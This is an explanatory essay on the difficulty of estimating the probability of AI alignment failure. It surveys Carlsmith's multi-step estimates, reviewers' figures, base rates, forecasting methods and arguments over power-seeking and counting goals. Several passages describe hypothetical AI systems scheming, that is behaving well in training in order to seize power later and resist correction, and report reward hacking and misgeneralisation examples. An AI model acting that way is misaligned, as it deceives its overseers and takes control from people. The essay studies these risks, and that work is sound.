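# Why it is hard to put a probability on the difficulty of aligning advanced AI

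## What a probability of alignment failure means

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, including in situations its training did not cover. A system that pursues other goals is misaligned. Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to align AI systems capable enough to cause a catastrophe if misaligned. Many people who study the question express their view of this difficulty, or of the danger that follows from it, as a probability. These probabilities range from well under 1% to over 90%. Surveyed AI researchers have given answers from 0% to 100%, and sceptics and worried experts still disagreed widely after debating the question with one another.

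A capable system with the wrong goals would have reason to resist correction, because power helps with almost any goal. This makes the problem different from an ordinary malfunction. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares misalignment with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but does not try to spread.

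Alignment would be hard if the normal way of building a useful system tended to produce one with the wrong goals. Machine-learning developers search for a system that does well on some measure of behaviour. They do not write in its goals and mostly cannot inspect them afterwards, so a system can test well and still have goals nobody wanted. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who reviewed the analysis, illustrated the dispute with planes and trousers in his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Planes crash unless engineers work hard to prevent it. Someone could make exploding trousers by pouring gunpowder into the pockets, but no sensible way of making trousers would produce them. Garfinkel thought it was an open question where "a useful AI system that is very unlikely to kill everyone" falls between these two cases.

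The dispute is about AI systems that could take control of the world away from people, and nobody has built one yet. Good behaviour in present models therefore does not settle it. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes most current large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as "pretty well aligned" but still expresses great worry about future models.

### Misalignment, catastrophe and extinction

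A figure quoted as "the risk from AI" may be the chance that advanced AI turns out misaligned, the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe, or the chance that it kills everyone, and these probabilities can differ a great deal.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes it from a catastrophic event, which it defines as one that affects about a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery. A totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove would count as an existential catastrophe even if people survived under it. Carlsmith likewise counted some futures in which humans survive but lose the resources and opportunities to pursue their own ends. Quoting his figure for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction therefore overstates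 that chance.

Misalignment need not lead to existential catastrophe. Operators may catch a misaligned system early, or the damage may be only financial. AI can also cause existential catastrophe without being misaligned, for instance if a small group used obedient systems to seize power permanently. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's analysis, estimated a 30% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 from misaligned, power-seeking AI, and roughly 35% to 40% from AI by any route.

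### Building an estimate by multiplying steps

Carlsmith reached his own figure by breaking the scenario into six claims about the years up to 2070. He gave each claim a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true, so the six numbers can be multiplied. The systems he had in mind outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and they model the world accurately enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve. He defined an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation.

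| Step (each assumes the ones above it) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
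| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third step concerns alignment difficulty. Its 40% is the probability that one kind of system is much harder to build than another, not the share of advanced systems that will be misaligned. A system counts as aligned here if it never seeks power in unintended ways under the conditions it actually meets, even if it is not perfectly aligned. Carlsmith expected full alignment to be very difficult but was much less sure how difficult this lower standard would be to meet. He thought ordinary testing would expose many problems, and that regulation, liability and public backlash would make firms wary of doubtful systems.

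Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the draft and give their own probabilities for its steps. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists twelve reviewers whose reviews are public. Eleven gave a probability for alignment difficulty, ranging from 0.1% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to 95% (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long focused on the dangers of AI). The median is 65%, well above Carlsmith's own estimate.

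The figures in that range don't all measure the same thing. Garfinkel gave 15% but was unsure what counted as misalignment, so he assumed some minimum level of seriousness. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, accepted the 40% but put the vast majority of it on systems that are only "subtly misaligned". The 95% comes from *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, where Soares used a shorter, three-step version of the argument. Its alignment step assumes only that the systems are feasible, and Carlsmith's own figure for that step is 35%. Soares also used his own, broader concept of the systems worth worrying about. On the six-step wording, the highest answer is 80%, from an anonymous software engineer.

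That engineer's overall probability of catastrophe was 2%. Aschenbrenner gave the same probability as Carlsmith for alignment being difficult, but his total was about 0.5%, a tenth of Carlsmith's. It was lower because he expected the systems to arrive later, thought competing powers would keep a misaligned system in check, and doubted that losing power to subtly misaligned systems would be so terrible. Soares multiplied 85%, 95% and 95% to get 77%. Thorstad's total was 0.00002%, nearly four million times smaller. Some of this spread comes from disagreement about alignment, but a good deal of it comes from disagreement about what people would do once alignment had failed.

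Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make the result too low. Someone who is reluctant to go above 90% on anything will rate a ten-step story at 35%, however solid each step is. People also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true, so they treat the steps as more independent than they are. Critics call this the multi-stage fallacy, and Soares thought even his 77% was somewhat too low because of it. In response, Carlsmith redid his estimate with three steps and again got about 5%, though he admitted that by then he was used to thinking in six. He also noted that using only one or two steps can hide how many things have to go wrong. He regarded the product as a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all six claims being true.

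In May 2022 he added a note raising his total estimate to over 10%, without restating the six steps. When he joined the AI company Anthropic in late 2025, he wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he was substantially more worried about existential risk from misalignment than the median view there.

### Credence, evidence and scoring

A probability of alignment failure is a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. The questionnaire that Aschenbrenner answered defines credences by the choices people would make. For example, a person could choose between winning a prize if a claim comes true and winning the same prize if a ten-sided die lands on 1. Someone who prefers the die has a credence below 10% in the claim. On this definition, everyone has credences about alignment, including people who dislike stating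 them.

How far evidence should move a credence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Suppose a person has a 10% credence that alignment is hard, and a test on a new model gives a result that would occur 60% of the time if alignment is hard and 20% of the time if it is easy. The likelihood ratio is 3. Out of 100 imagined worlds, alignment is hard in 10, and 6 of those show the result. It is easy in the other 90, and 18 of those show it. Alignment is therefore hard in 6 of the 24 worlds that show the result, so the credence should rise to 25%. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 9 by 3 gives the same answer, 3 to 9.

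Raising the probability that alignment is hard from 10% to 90% takes a combined likelihood ratio of 81, or four independent results that are each three times as likely if alignment is hard as if it is easy. Agreeing on the ratios is harder than doing this arithmetic. If two people both start at 10%, and one thinks a test result is three times as likely if alignment is hard while the other thinks it is three times as likely if alignment is easy, the same result moves the first to 25% and the second to just under 4%.

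For many kinds of forecast, we can find out whose probabilities deserve trust. A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about one in five of the claims they give 20% comes true. The Brier score measures accuracy on each question as the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the catastrophe happens by 2070, Carlsmith's original 5% scores (0.05 − 1)², or about 0.90, and Soares's 77% scores about 0.05. If it does not happen, they score 0.0025 and about 0.59.

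A single score depends mostly on luck. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 20% to each of ten unrelated claims, there is about a one in nine chance that none of them will come true. Small probabilities are even harder to check. If a kind of event happens 10% of the time, it takes nearly 600 independent questions before the gap in average Brier score between a forecaster who always answers 10% and one who always answers 5% is twice its typical random error.

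Forecasts of an existential catastrophe from AI can be checked at most once, and if the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to check them. Reaching 2070 safely would do little to distinguish between the lower estimates, since that outcome has a probability of 95% on Carlsmith's first figure and 99.5% on Aschenbrenner's, a likelihood ratio of about 1.05. It would be stronger evidence against Soares's estimate, which gave that outcome 23%. The alignment step may never be resolved, because there is no agreed way to measure whether one system was "much harder" to build than another. Carlsmith said that his claims were too imprecise to forecast in the way a prediction market would require.

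### Randomness and ignorance

A probability can also express two different kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness in the world, as in the roll of a fair die. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of facts that may already be fixed. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, combines the two in one example. Someone is about to roll a six-sided die after seeing only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is 1/3 judging by the visible sides, 1/6 if no hidden side has a star, and 4/6 if every hidden side has one. Seeing the hidden sides would settle which number is right. CSET considers ignorance the dominant form of uncertainty in AI risk.

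Whether a given training method produces systems with the intended goals is largely a fact about the method. A 40% credence in alignment failure describes uncertainty about that fact, and it doesn't imply that four developers in ten will fail. Aschenbrenner had argued that many different AI systems were unlikely to go wrong in the same way at the same time. Carlsmith replied that they share an obvious common cause, because if nobody has worked out how to align such systems, everyone who builds them will build misaligned ones.

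There is hardly any experience from which to estimate the probability of alignment failure. No earlier society left a record of building machines more capable than itself, so there is no past failure rate to start from. Nobody can test the systems directly, because they have not been built yet. Garfinkel found it hard to assign a probability partly because he could not picture how misaligned AI would exert power, or how it would come to do so.

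The probability therefore depends heavily on conceptual arguments, which reason from general principles about what future AI will be like, and able people weigh the same argument very differently. Carlsmith worries that a system trained towards some goal will recognise that gaining power, and behaving well until it can, serves that goal. It seemed to Garfinkel that training which consistently penalised violence and coercion would have to fail on an enormous scale to produce a system bent on conquest. Neither could give the other's argument a likelihood ratio that both would accept.

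It is also unclear which considerations belong in the estimate. Carlsmith reported that his central figure moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he was thinking about, and that low and high guesses for each step gave totals from about 1% to 40%. He also worried more generally that detailed pictures of the future like his tend to be wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had thought of.

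## The search for past cases to count

Forecasters have no past rate of alignment failure to start from, so those who want a first estimate look for events that resemble it. Insurers estimate a driver's risk in the same way, by counting crashes among similar drivers. If 50 in every 1,000 crashed last year, the driver's risk starts at 5%. This frequency is called a base rate, and the drivers counted form a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one for their frequencies to apply to it. Good forecasters usually start from a base rate and then adjust it for what is special about the case. Many sceptics about AI catastrophe rely heavily on base rates.

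It is hard to choose which past cases to count because any event belongs to many classes at once. The logician John Venn illustrated this with invented statistics in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. In his example, living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). John Smith is English and consumptive, so the two statistics support opposite advice for him, though both are true. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later recommended using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics, but classes contain fewer cases as they narrow. The narrowest class contains only John Smith, who has not yet been to Madeira, so it has no past cases to count.

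Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Many of them thought it affected only theories that define probability as a frequency, but Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the other main theories face versions of it, including those that treat probabilities as credences. He proposed treating every probability as relative to a description, so that Smith has one chance as an Englishman, another as a consumptive, and no single "real" chance. This removes the puzzle about which figure is correct, but Hájek conceded that Smith still wouldn't know whether to sail.

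### Laplace's rule

When there are only a few past cases, forecasters often use the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the 18th century. If *s* of *n* past cases ended in a certain way, the rule gives a probability of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next one will too. This is the same as adding two imaginary cases to the count, one that ended that way and one that didn't. The rule assumes that every underlying rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely before anyone looked at the cases, and that the next case comes from the same process as the earlier ones.

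| Cases counted | Calculation | Probability for the next case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 50% |
| No failures in 20 | 1/22 | 4.5% |
| 3 displacements in 4 | 4/6 | 67% |

The first row applies to someone who thinks advanced AI has no precedent. The second applies to someone who counts 20 earlier technologies, none of which escaped human control. The third might apply to someone who lists four occasions when a more capable group met a less capable one and judges that three ended in displacement. All three use the formula correctly, and their answers differ almost entirely because they count different cases.

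The 50% in the first row depends on how the question is divided up, even though it looks neutral. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if four safeguards all fail, and a forecaster who knows nothing about them gives each a 50% chance of failing. The chance that all four fail is about 6% if they fail independently, but 50% if they always fail together. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, examined a model with layers of this sort and argued that, for someone with no view either way, the relationship between the layers makes the probability of doom higher than it first appears.

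### Classes proposed for advanced AI

People most often compare advanced AI with the arrival of humans among other animals. The usual arguments that an advanced AI would gather resources and protect itself concern intelligence in general, so they ought to apply to clever animals too, and fossils record extinctions that forecasters can count. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected base rates for the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he took to be superhuman. About 67% of the genera of very large animals died out soon after humans arrived. But humans are one of four living genera of great apes, and the other three have caused no extinctions that he knows of. The same extinctions therefore give an average of 17% over the four great ape genera and 0.9% over all 72 genera of primates.

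Sceptics use the other apes as evidence that greater intelligence alone does not doom other species. Carlsmith observed that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Richards and colleagues know of no nonhuman species that wiped out a less intelligent one. *A response to the Richards et al* replies that the size of the gap matters, and that humans could probably not have endangered rhinos if they had been only somewhat cleverer than them. If so, humans are the only past case to count. The analogy between humans and AI also fails where it matters most for alignment, because mammoths had no say in what humans would want, whereas AI developers choose how to train their systems.

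Using past inventions as the reference class gives lower estimates. Freitas-Groff listed inventions that someone might once have feared would cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. He then applied a variant of Laplace's rule that adds half an imaginary case each of extinction and survival, instead of a whole one. Counting every invention separately, about 90 of them, gives a 0.5% chance of extinction within ten years of the next invention. Grouping them into about ten categories gives 4.5%. Ten categories without an extinction are only weak evidence of safety, because even if each had carried a 37% chance of extinction, there would still have been a 1% chance of surviving them all. The count also has a selection effect, since people can only make it if humanity has not gone extinct.

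Firms sell AI systems, governments regulate them and engineers repair them, as with earlier inventions. But steam engines and electricity had no goals and could not work against a repair. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor still take past technology as the natural comparison. They expect established patterns, such as the slow spread of new technologies through an economy, to hold for AI unless specific evidence suggests otherwise. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that they jump from "impacts arrive gradually" to treating AI as continuous with earlier technology. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the premise that advanced AI will spread slowly.

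Accidents in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries are closer to alignment in that they involve complicated systems, commercial pressure, and tests that miss rare combinations of events. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies a method from this field, which treats accidents as failures of control instead of looking only for broken parts. It identifies conditions that contribute to accidents but gives no failure rate. Its cases are also control systems in which AI is one component, which differs from losing control of the most advanced AI in general. Where failure rates exist, they depend on what counts as a failure. Freitas-Groff's figures for serious product defects, which draw on car recalls, drug withdrawals and the American standard for acceptable cancer risk, run from about two in ten billion to 58.5%. Mechanical parts also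 don't behave better when they are being inspected, as an AI system might.

Employers and rulers have always depended on people with goals of their own, who may know more than their overseers and can behave well until an opportunity comes. Many have embezzled money or staged coups, but the rate of betrayal depends on what is counted. Very few officers ever attempt a coup, yet a much larger share of dictators have been overthrown in one. Human rates could understate the risk from advanced AI, because people fear prison, usually have some loyalty to those around them, and are never so capable that everyone else together could not stop them. The rates could also overstate the risk, because AI developers can train a system from scratch and test copies of it in thousands of staged situations, which no employer can do with an employee.

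Freitas-Groff considered governments and corporations, which are arguably more intelligent than any individual, and asked how much they control. The answer is 9% if measured by governments' share of the world's assets, and 99.9% if measured by the share of people who are citizens of some state. Organisations are made of people, so it is hard to separate what belongs to the organisation from what belongs to its members.

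The last class is the AI models that developers have already released. They have the most in common with future systems, including much of the training method, and none has taken over the world. But *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that AI at the time was not capable enough to allow a loss of control, so the record of released models is weak evidence about models that could take over.

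Freitas-Groff's combined estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and weighted the reference classes. His estimates of the share of humanity's resources that AI would come to control ranged from 5% to 60%. Both sets of estimates are about outcomes, and the classes behind them contain hardly any evidence about how hard it is to give a machine the intended goals. One complaint is that this is "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the comparison it favours. He replied that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which ones a high estimate has to rely on. That is a fair defence, though he set the weights by his own judgment and gave the most to the comparison with species.

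### Narayanan and Kapoor against the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right, and that all three fail for existential risk from AI.

The inductive way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor place events on a spectrum by how hard this is. Coin tosses are the easiest. Estimates of car accidents might vary by 20% depending on the data chosen, which insurers can tolerate. Political events are harder, though a forecaster could still compare Greece's possible exit from the euro with past failed negotiations or with countries leaving international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction from AI much harder still, because they think animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly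 accidents provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

The deductive way to get a probability is to calculate it from a trusted model. A poker player can work out the odds of drawing a card because the contents of the deck are known. Nobody has such a model of technological progress and how governments will handle it. Some researchers have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive from estimates of the computation a brain performs. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these estimates tenuous, and note that the estimates don't address whether such AI can be controlled.

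That leaves subjective judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers". A good track record isn't enough to make an unexplained forecast credible. If a forecaster who had called elections correctly announced without explanation that aliens would land within a year, nobody would believe it. Track records also reveal very little about skill with rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast. One always reports it, and the other does too, except that this forecaster never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster comes out ahead would take about a trillion forecasts with the Brier score, or about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which penalises forecasters more the less probability they gave to what happened.

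Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, much of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 80,000 questions would be enough with the Brier score, which is still far more than any forecaster's record contains. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who puts 0% on something that then happens, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages unsure forecasters to err toward higher probabilities.

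They accept that people can attach probabilities to unique events, but they object to governments restricting people's freedom based on numbers that nobody can justify to those who lose out. They also rely on reference classes more than their argument suggests, since expecting AI to follow the pattern of earlier technologies means choosing a class, even if it yields no percentage.

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, replied that everyone already makes forecasts about AI, often in words that hide how much people disagree. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor had said that restricting AI development was likely to increase existential risk, and Hickman asked by how much. Numbers also let people track how opinion changes. In December 2021 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine before 2023 at 34%, and by 11 February 2022 they had raised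 it to 70%, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on 24 February. Hickman argued that policymakers can learn the warning signs of a catastrophe from such exercises, and that forecasters who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress should lose some credibility.

In one of Hickman's examples, a person gives AI catastrophe a one-in-a-million chance and a huge AI-enabled cyberattack a 1% chance. After such an attack, the person raises the chance of catastrophe to one in a thousand. That increase is too large, because learning that an event one thought 1% likely has happened can multiply any other credence by at most 100, which here gives one in ten thousand. The error is visible only because the example uses numbers, which gives some support to Hickman's case for using them.

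The Ukraine example is less useful for alignment because that question was resolved within eleven weeks, and forecasters could draw on previous wars and visible troop movements. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI milestones are useful and that people can build a track record on them. The remaining dispute is whether skill at predicting what AI will be able to do carries over to predicting whether it will escape control, and no track record yet shows whether it does.

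### What asteroids have that alignment lacks

Narayanan and Kapoor allow one exception. Scientists can estimate the chance that an asteroid will destroy a civilisation, though nobody has seen this happen. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency falls as the energy rises, so they can extend the curve to impacts larger than any observed. Data from nuclear weapons tests, combined with physics, indicate how large an impact would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. The curve then gives the frequency of impacts of that size.

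People can forecast an unprecedented event well if they understand the mechanism behind it. Laplace applied his rule to 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise tomorrow, but he added that the odds were far greater for anyone who knew what governs the days and seasons. Astronomers have likewise searched the sky for the largest asteroids and worked out their orbits, and the estimates that Freitas-Groff quotes from the philosopher Toby Ord put the danger this century at a hundredth of the long-run average.

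For alignment, the equivalent would be a measure of misalignment in weak systems, a law for how it changes as systems grow more capable, and an estimate of how capable a misaligned system must be to take over. The law is the part most clearly missing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists the conditions under which alignment gets easier or harder with greater capability among the main gaps in the evidence, so researchers don't yet know the direction of the change. They could also try to build an estimate from parts, as engineers do. *The Singapore Consensus* suggests taking the most promising methods of controlling AI and estimating how likely each is to succeed. Both approaches have a problem that asteroid estimates don't. Developers change their methods when they find a fault, so measurements of old models may not describe new ones.

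Success with weaker systems is evidence about stronger ones only to the extent that rival hypotheses lead us to expect different results from the weaker systems. Suppose developers have released 20 models and all have behaved well. Laplace's rule gives the next one a 4.5% chance of failing, but it assumes that the next model is the same kind of case as the first 20. Someone who thinks alignment becomes hard only once a system is capable enough to take over would also have expected those 20 good results. Say that each model has a 95% chance of behaving well if alignment stays easy and a 90% chance if it becomes hard later. Twenty independent good results would then lower a 50% credence that it becomes hard later to about 25%. Models that share training methods are far from independent, so the true shift should be smaller. The record should be more reassuring than that to anyone who expects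 problems to show early, and less so to anyone who expects a capable system to hide them.

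## Arguments from theory as evidence

With few past cases to count, most estimates of alignment difficulty lean on a handful of conceptual arguments.

### Arguments that alignment is hard

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that power helps with almost any goal, whether curing cancer or making paperclips. If he is right, developers could produce a power-seeking system without rewarding it for seeking power.

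Training also lets developers control a system's behaviour directly, but its goals only indirectly. Sometimes they reward the wrong thing. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomato plants and learned to put a bucket over its head. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a sensible reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The researchers could not have told from its behaviour during training whether its goal was to collect the coin or to reach that spot.

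*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines in more detail his worry that a system might behave well in training only to gain power later, and calls such a system a schemer. If that strategy works, a very wide range of goals would lead to good behaviour in training, while the goals that developers want are few and specific. Carlsmith gave about a 25% chance that standard methods would produce a schemer, assuming that they produce a goal-directed system that understands its situation and is somewhat better than humans.

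Engineers usually learn from their failures, but if an AI system succeeded in taking over, nobody could correct the mistake. Alignment methods therefore have to work the first time they are used on a system capable of taking over. Developers can test them beforehand only on systems that lack this capability, and a system that was scheming, or pretending to be aligned in order to gain power later, would pass those tests.

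### Arguments that training will work

One reply is that training shapes goals directly. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the idea that an AI has a separate slot in its mind for a goal, which training might fill with the wrong one. On their view, a goal is only a convenient description of a pattern of behaviour, so a system that has learned the right behaviour has the right goal in every sense that matters. They imagine a hospital program that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Even with enormous search power, they argue, it would not blackmail the management into cancelling surgery, and would be more likely to recommend cleaning the operating room for ever and never operating. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, about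 250 times lower than Carlsmith's figure, though his is conditional on a particular kind of system.

Training on human data may also teach systems human values. In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials and cure cancer as quickly as possible. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an older chatbot model, and it refused, on the grounds that the aim was to save lives and not cause needless harm. He argues that systems trained on human writing already understand what people mean, so nobody has to spell out every value for them. His test is good evidence against the fear that a machine would take its instructions literally, but much weaker evidence about schemers, because they would give the same answer.

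Finally, failures may show early, while developers can still fix them. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that, in the coin game, placing the coin at random in a couple of per cent of training episodes was enough to correct the agent. Thorstad also expects wrong generalisations to become rarer as systems train in more varied environments. But the fault in the coin game was easy to fix because anyone could see the agent run past the coin. Repeated repairs are evidence that a developer is getting better at fixing faults, but also that it failed to predict them.

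### Why an argument does not come with a probability

If an argument is valid, its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, so the conclusion is at least as probable as all the premises being true together. Three independent premises at 90% each have a 73% chance of all being true. If the conclusion also has a 10% chance of being true when a premise fails, its total probability rises to 76%. Two people can agree that an argument is valid and still reach very different totals, because validity doesn't determine any of these probabilities.

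Premises that nearly everyone accepts are often too weak to show that AI would cause a catastrophe. Few would deny that power would help with most goals, but Thorstad points out that the argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim, that many intelligent agents would probably pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but not dangerous. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that countries seek power without obliterating every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere.

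How likely is an AI to care so little about people that it would accept their disempowerment to achieve its goal? Many answers depend, openly or not, on counting possible goals.

### Counting goals

The counting argument for scheming is that far more goals would make a system scheme than would make it behave well sincerely, so, other things equal, training will probably produce a schemer. The weak point is the assumption that other things are equal. Suppose there are 1,000 bad goals and one good one. If training is equally likely to arrive at each, the chance of a bad goal is 99.9%. If training is 10,000 times more likely to arrive at the good goal than at any particular bad one, the chance of a bad goal is about 9%. The count is the same in both cases, but the result changes with the measure, which is the rule for how much weight each possibility gets.

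Belrose and Pope tested this style of reasoning on a question with a known answer. Researchers had trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The number of ways to get all 992 right while answering the other problems in any way at all has about 430 million digits, and almost all of these ways get most of the other problems wrong. Judging by these counts, we would expect the network to memorise its examples and learn nothing about addition, but it learned to add. In another experiment, researchers deliberately produced networks that did memorise, scoring almost perfectly on their training examples and barely better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training passed close to such networks but still ended at one that was 98.5% accurate on new examples.

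Replies to the essay defended a better way of counting. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, argued for counting the settings of a network's internal parameters instead of the input-output rules they produce. Simple rules correspond to many more settings than complicated ones, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalise, but it does not settle whether they generalise to the goals people want. A crude goal may be simpler than a humane one, which favours schemers. But a schemer has to work out at each step how to appear aligned, and that extra work counts against it if training favours systems that use little computation. Carlsmith guessed that this disadvantage outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal. Both sides had a reasonable measure, and the two measures support opposite conclusions.

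The 2026 round of the dispute centered on an old puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. He considered an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle and asked how likely a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, is to be longer than the triangle's sides. The chance is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two end points at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning here until someone says how to choose the chord. Critics of counting arguments said that "a random superintelligent AI" is just as undefined. They added that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily.

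Defenders replied that refusing to count possible goals does not justify assuming even odds, since nobody would give a 50% chance to a superintelligent AI devoting itself to one arbitrary hobby. They also argued that friendly goals make up a tiny share of possible goals under nearly any measure that does not build friendliness in. Still, one defender, using numbers invented for illustration, began with odds thousands of digits long against a randomly configured network being friendly and ended with roughly even odds after training. Nearly all of that change came from assumptions about training. By the end, both sides accepted that a count is some evidence, but they disagreed about how much evidence it provides given how developers actually train systems.

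Theorists have tried to count goals precisely. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved theorems about which actions are best for "most" goals, where they start with one goal and generate others by swapping its rewards among the states of the agent's world. As a simplified case, imagine an agent that can either shut down or stay on and settle in one of three rooms. If every ranking of these four outcomes counts equally, shutdown comes first in a quarter of them, so three-quarters of possible agents would rather stay on.

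Thorstad objects by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. With nine such states and three rooms, the same method implies that three-quarters of agents would enter Dreamland. Assuming that a sensible agent would see the Dreamland states as much alike would avoid this result, but it would also abandon the rule that made staying on look likely. Thorstad adds that someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the street could rob, blackmail or murder her instead, and that listing more crimes does not make any of them more likely.

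Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea. He considers an agent whose goal is generated at random, under a few weak conditions, such as that the process favours no outcome in advance. He proves that this agent is more likely than not to prefer a situation that keeps every option it had and adds new ones. Most real choices close off some options while opening others, and in those cases the theory often can't predict which the agent will prefer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One action lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. A second action lets it raise any one outcome to 25%, with the others at about 8% each. An agent that finds nine outcomes good and one terrible prefers the first action, because it guarantees a good outcome, while an agent that likes only one outcome prefers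 the second, which gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%. We can't predict the choice by ranking the actions by power unless we know which kind of agent is more common.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also found that random desires produce some biases, including one towards preserving the agent's own desires, but Tarsney notes that Gallow does not count power-seeking among them. Tarsney's own results are strongest where an AI has a good chance of near-total power, which almost any goal would make attractive, and much weaker where many strong rivals keep one another in check. He does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

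A different approach is to study how far training on some requirements carries over to others. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) adapts the mathematics of how many examples a learner needs before it does well on new ones. It replaces examples with proxies, which are imperfect measures of what people want, and analyzes how many a system must learn from to do well on the whole family of proxies. This is closer to real training than counting goals is. But the guarantees depend on assumptions about how the family represents the intended objective and how the proxies the system has seen relate to the ones it hasn't. They won't reassure someone who doubts that the family includes "do not take over when you can".

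### Multiplying the steps

Multiplying the probabilities of six steps, as Carlsmith does, gives 26% if each step is 80% likely. This assumes the steps are independent and the catastrophe can happen in only one way. The table shows the totals under different assumptions, with every step still at 80%.

| How the steps relate | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8⁶ | 26% |
| Equal chance that every step is 95% likely or that every step is 65% likely | (0.95⁶ + 0.65⁶) ÷ 2 | 41% |
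| All true or all false together | 0.8 | 80% |
| Three independent routes of six steps each | 1 − (1 − 0.8⁶)³ | 60% |
| Three routes that share their first three steps | 0.8³ × (1 − (1 − 0.8³)³) | 45% |

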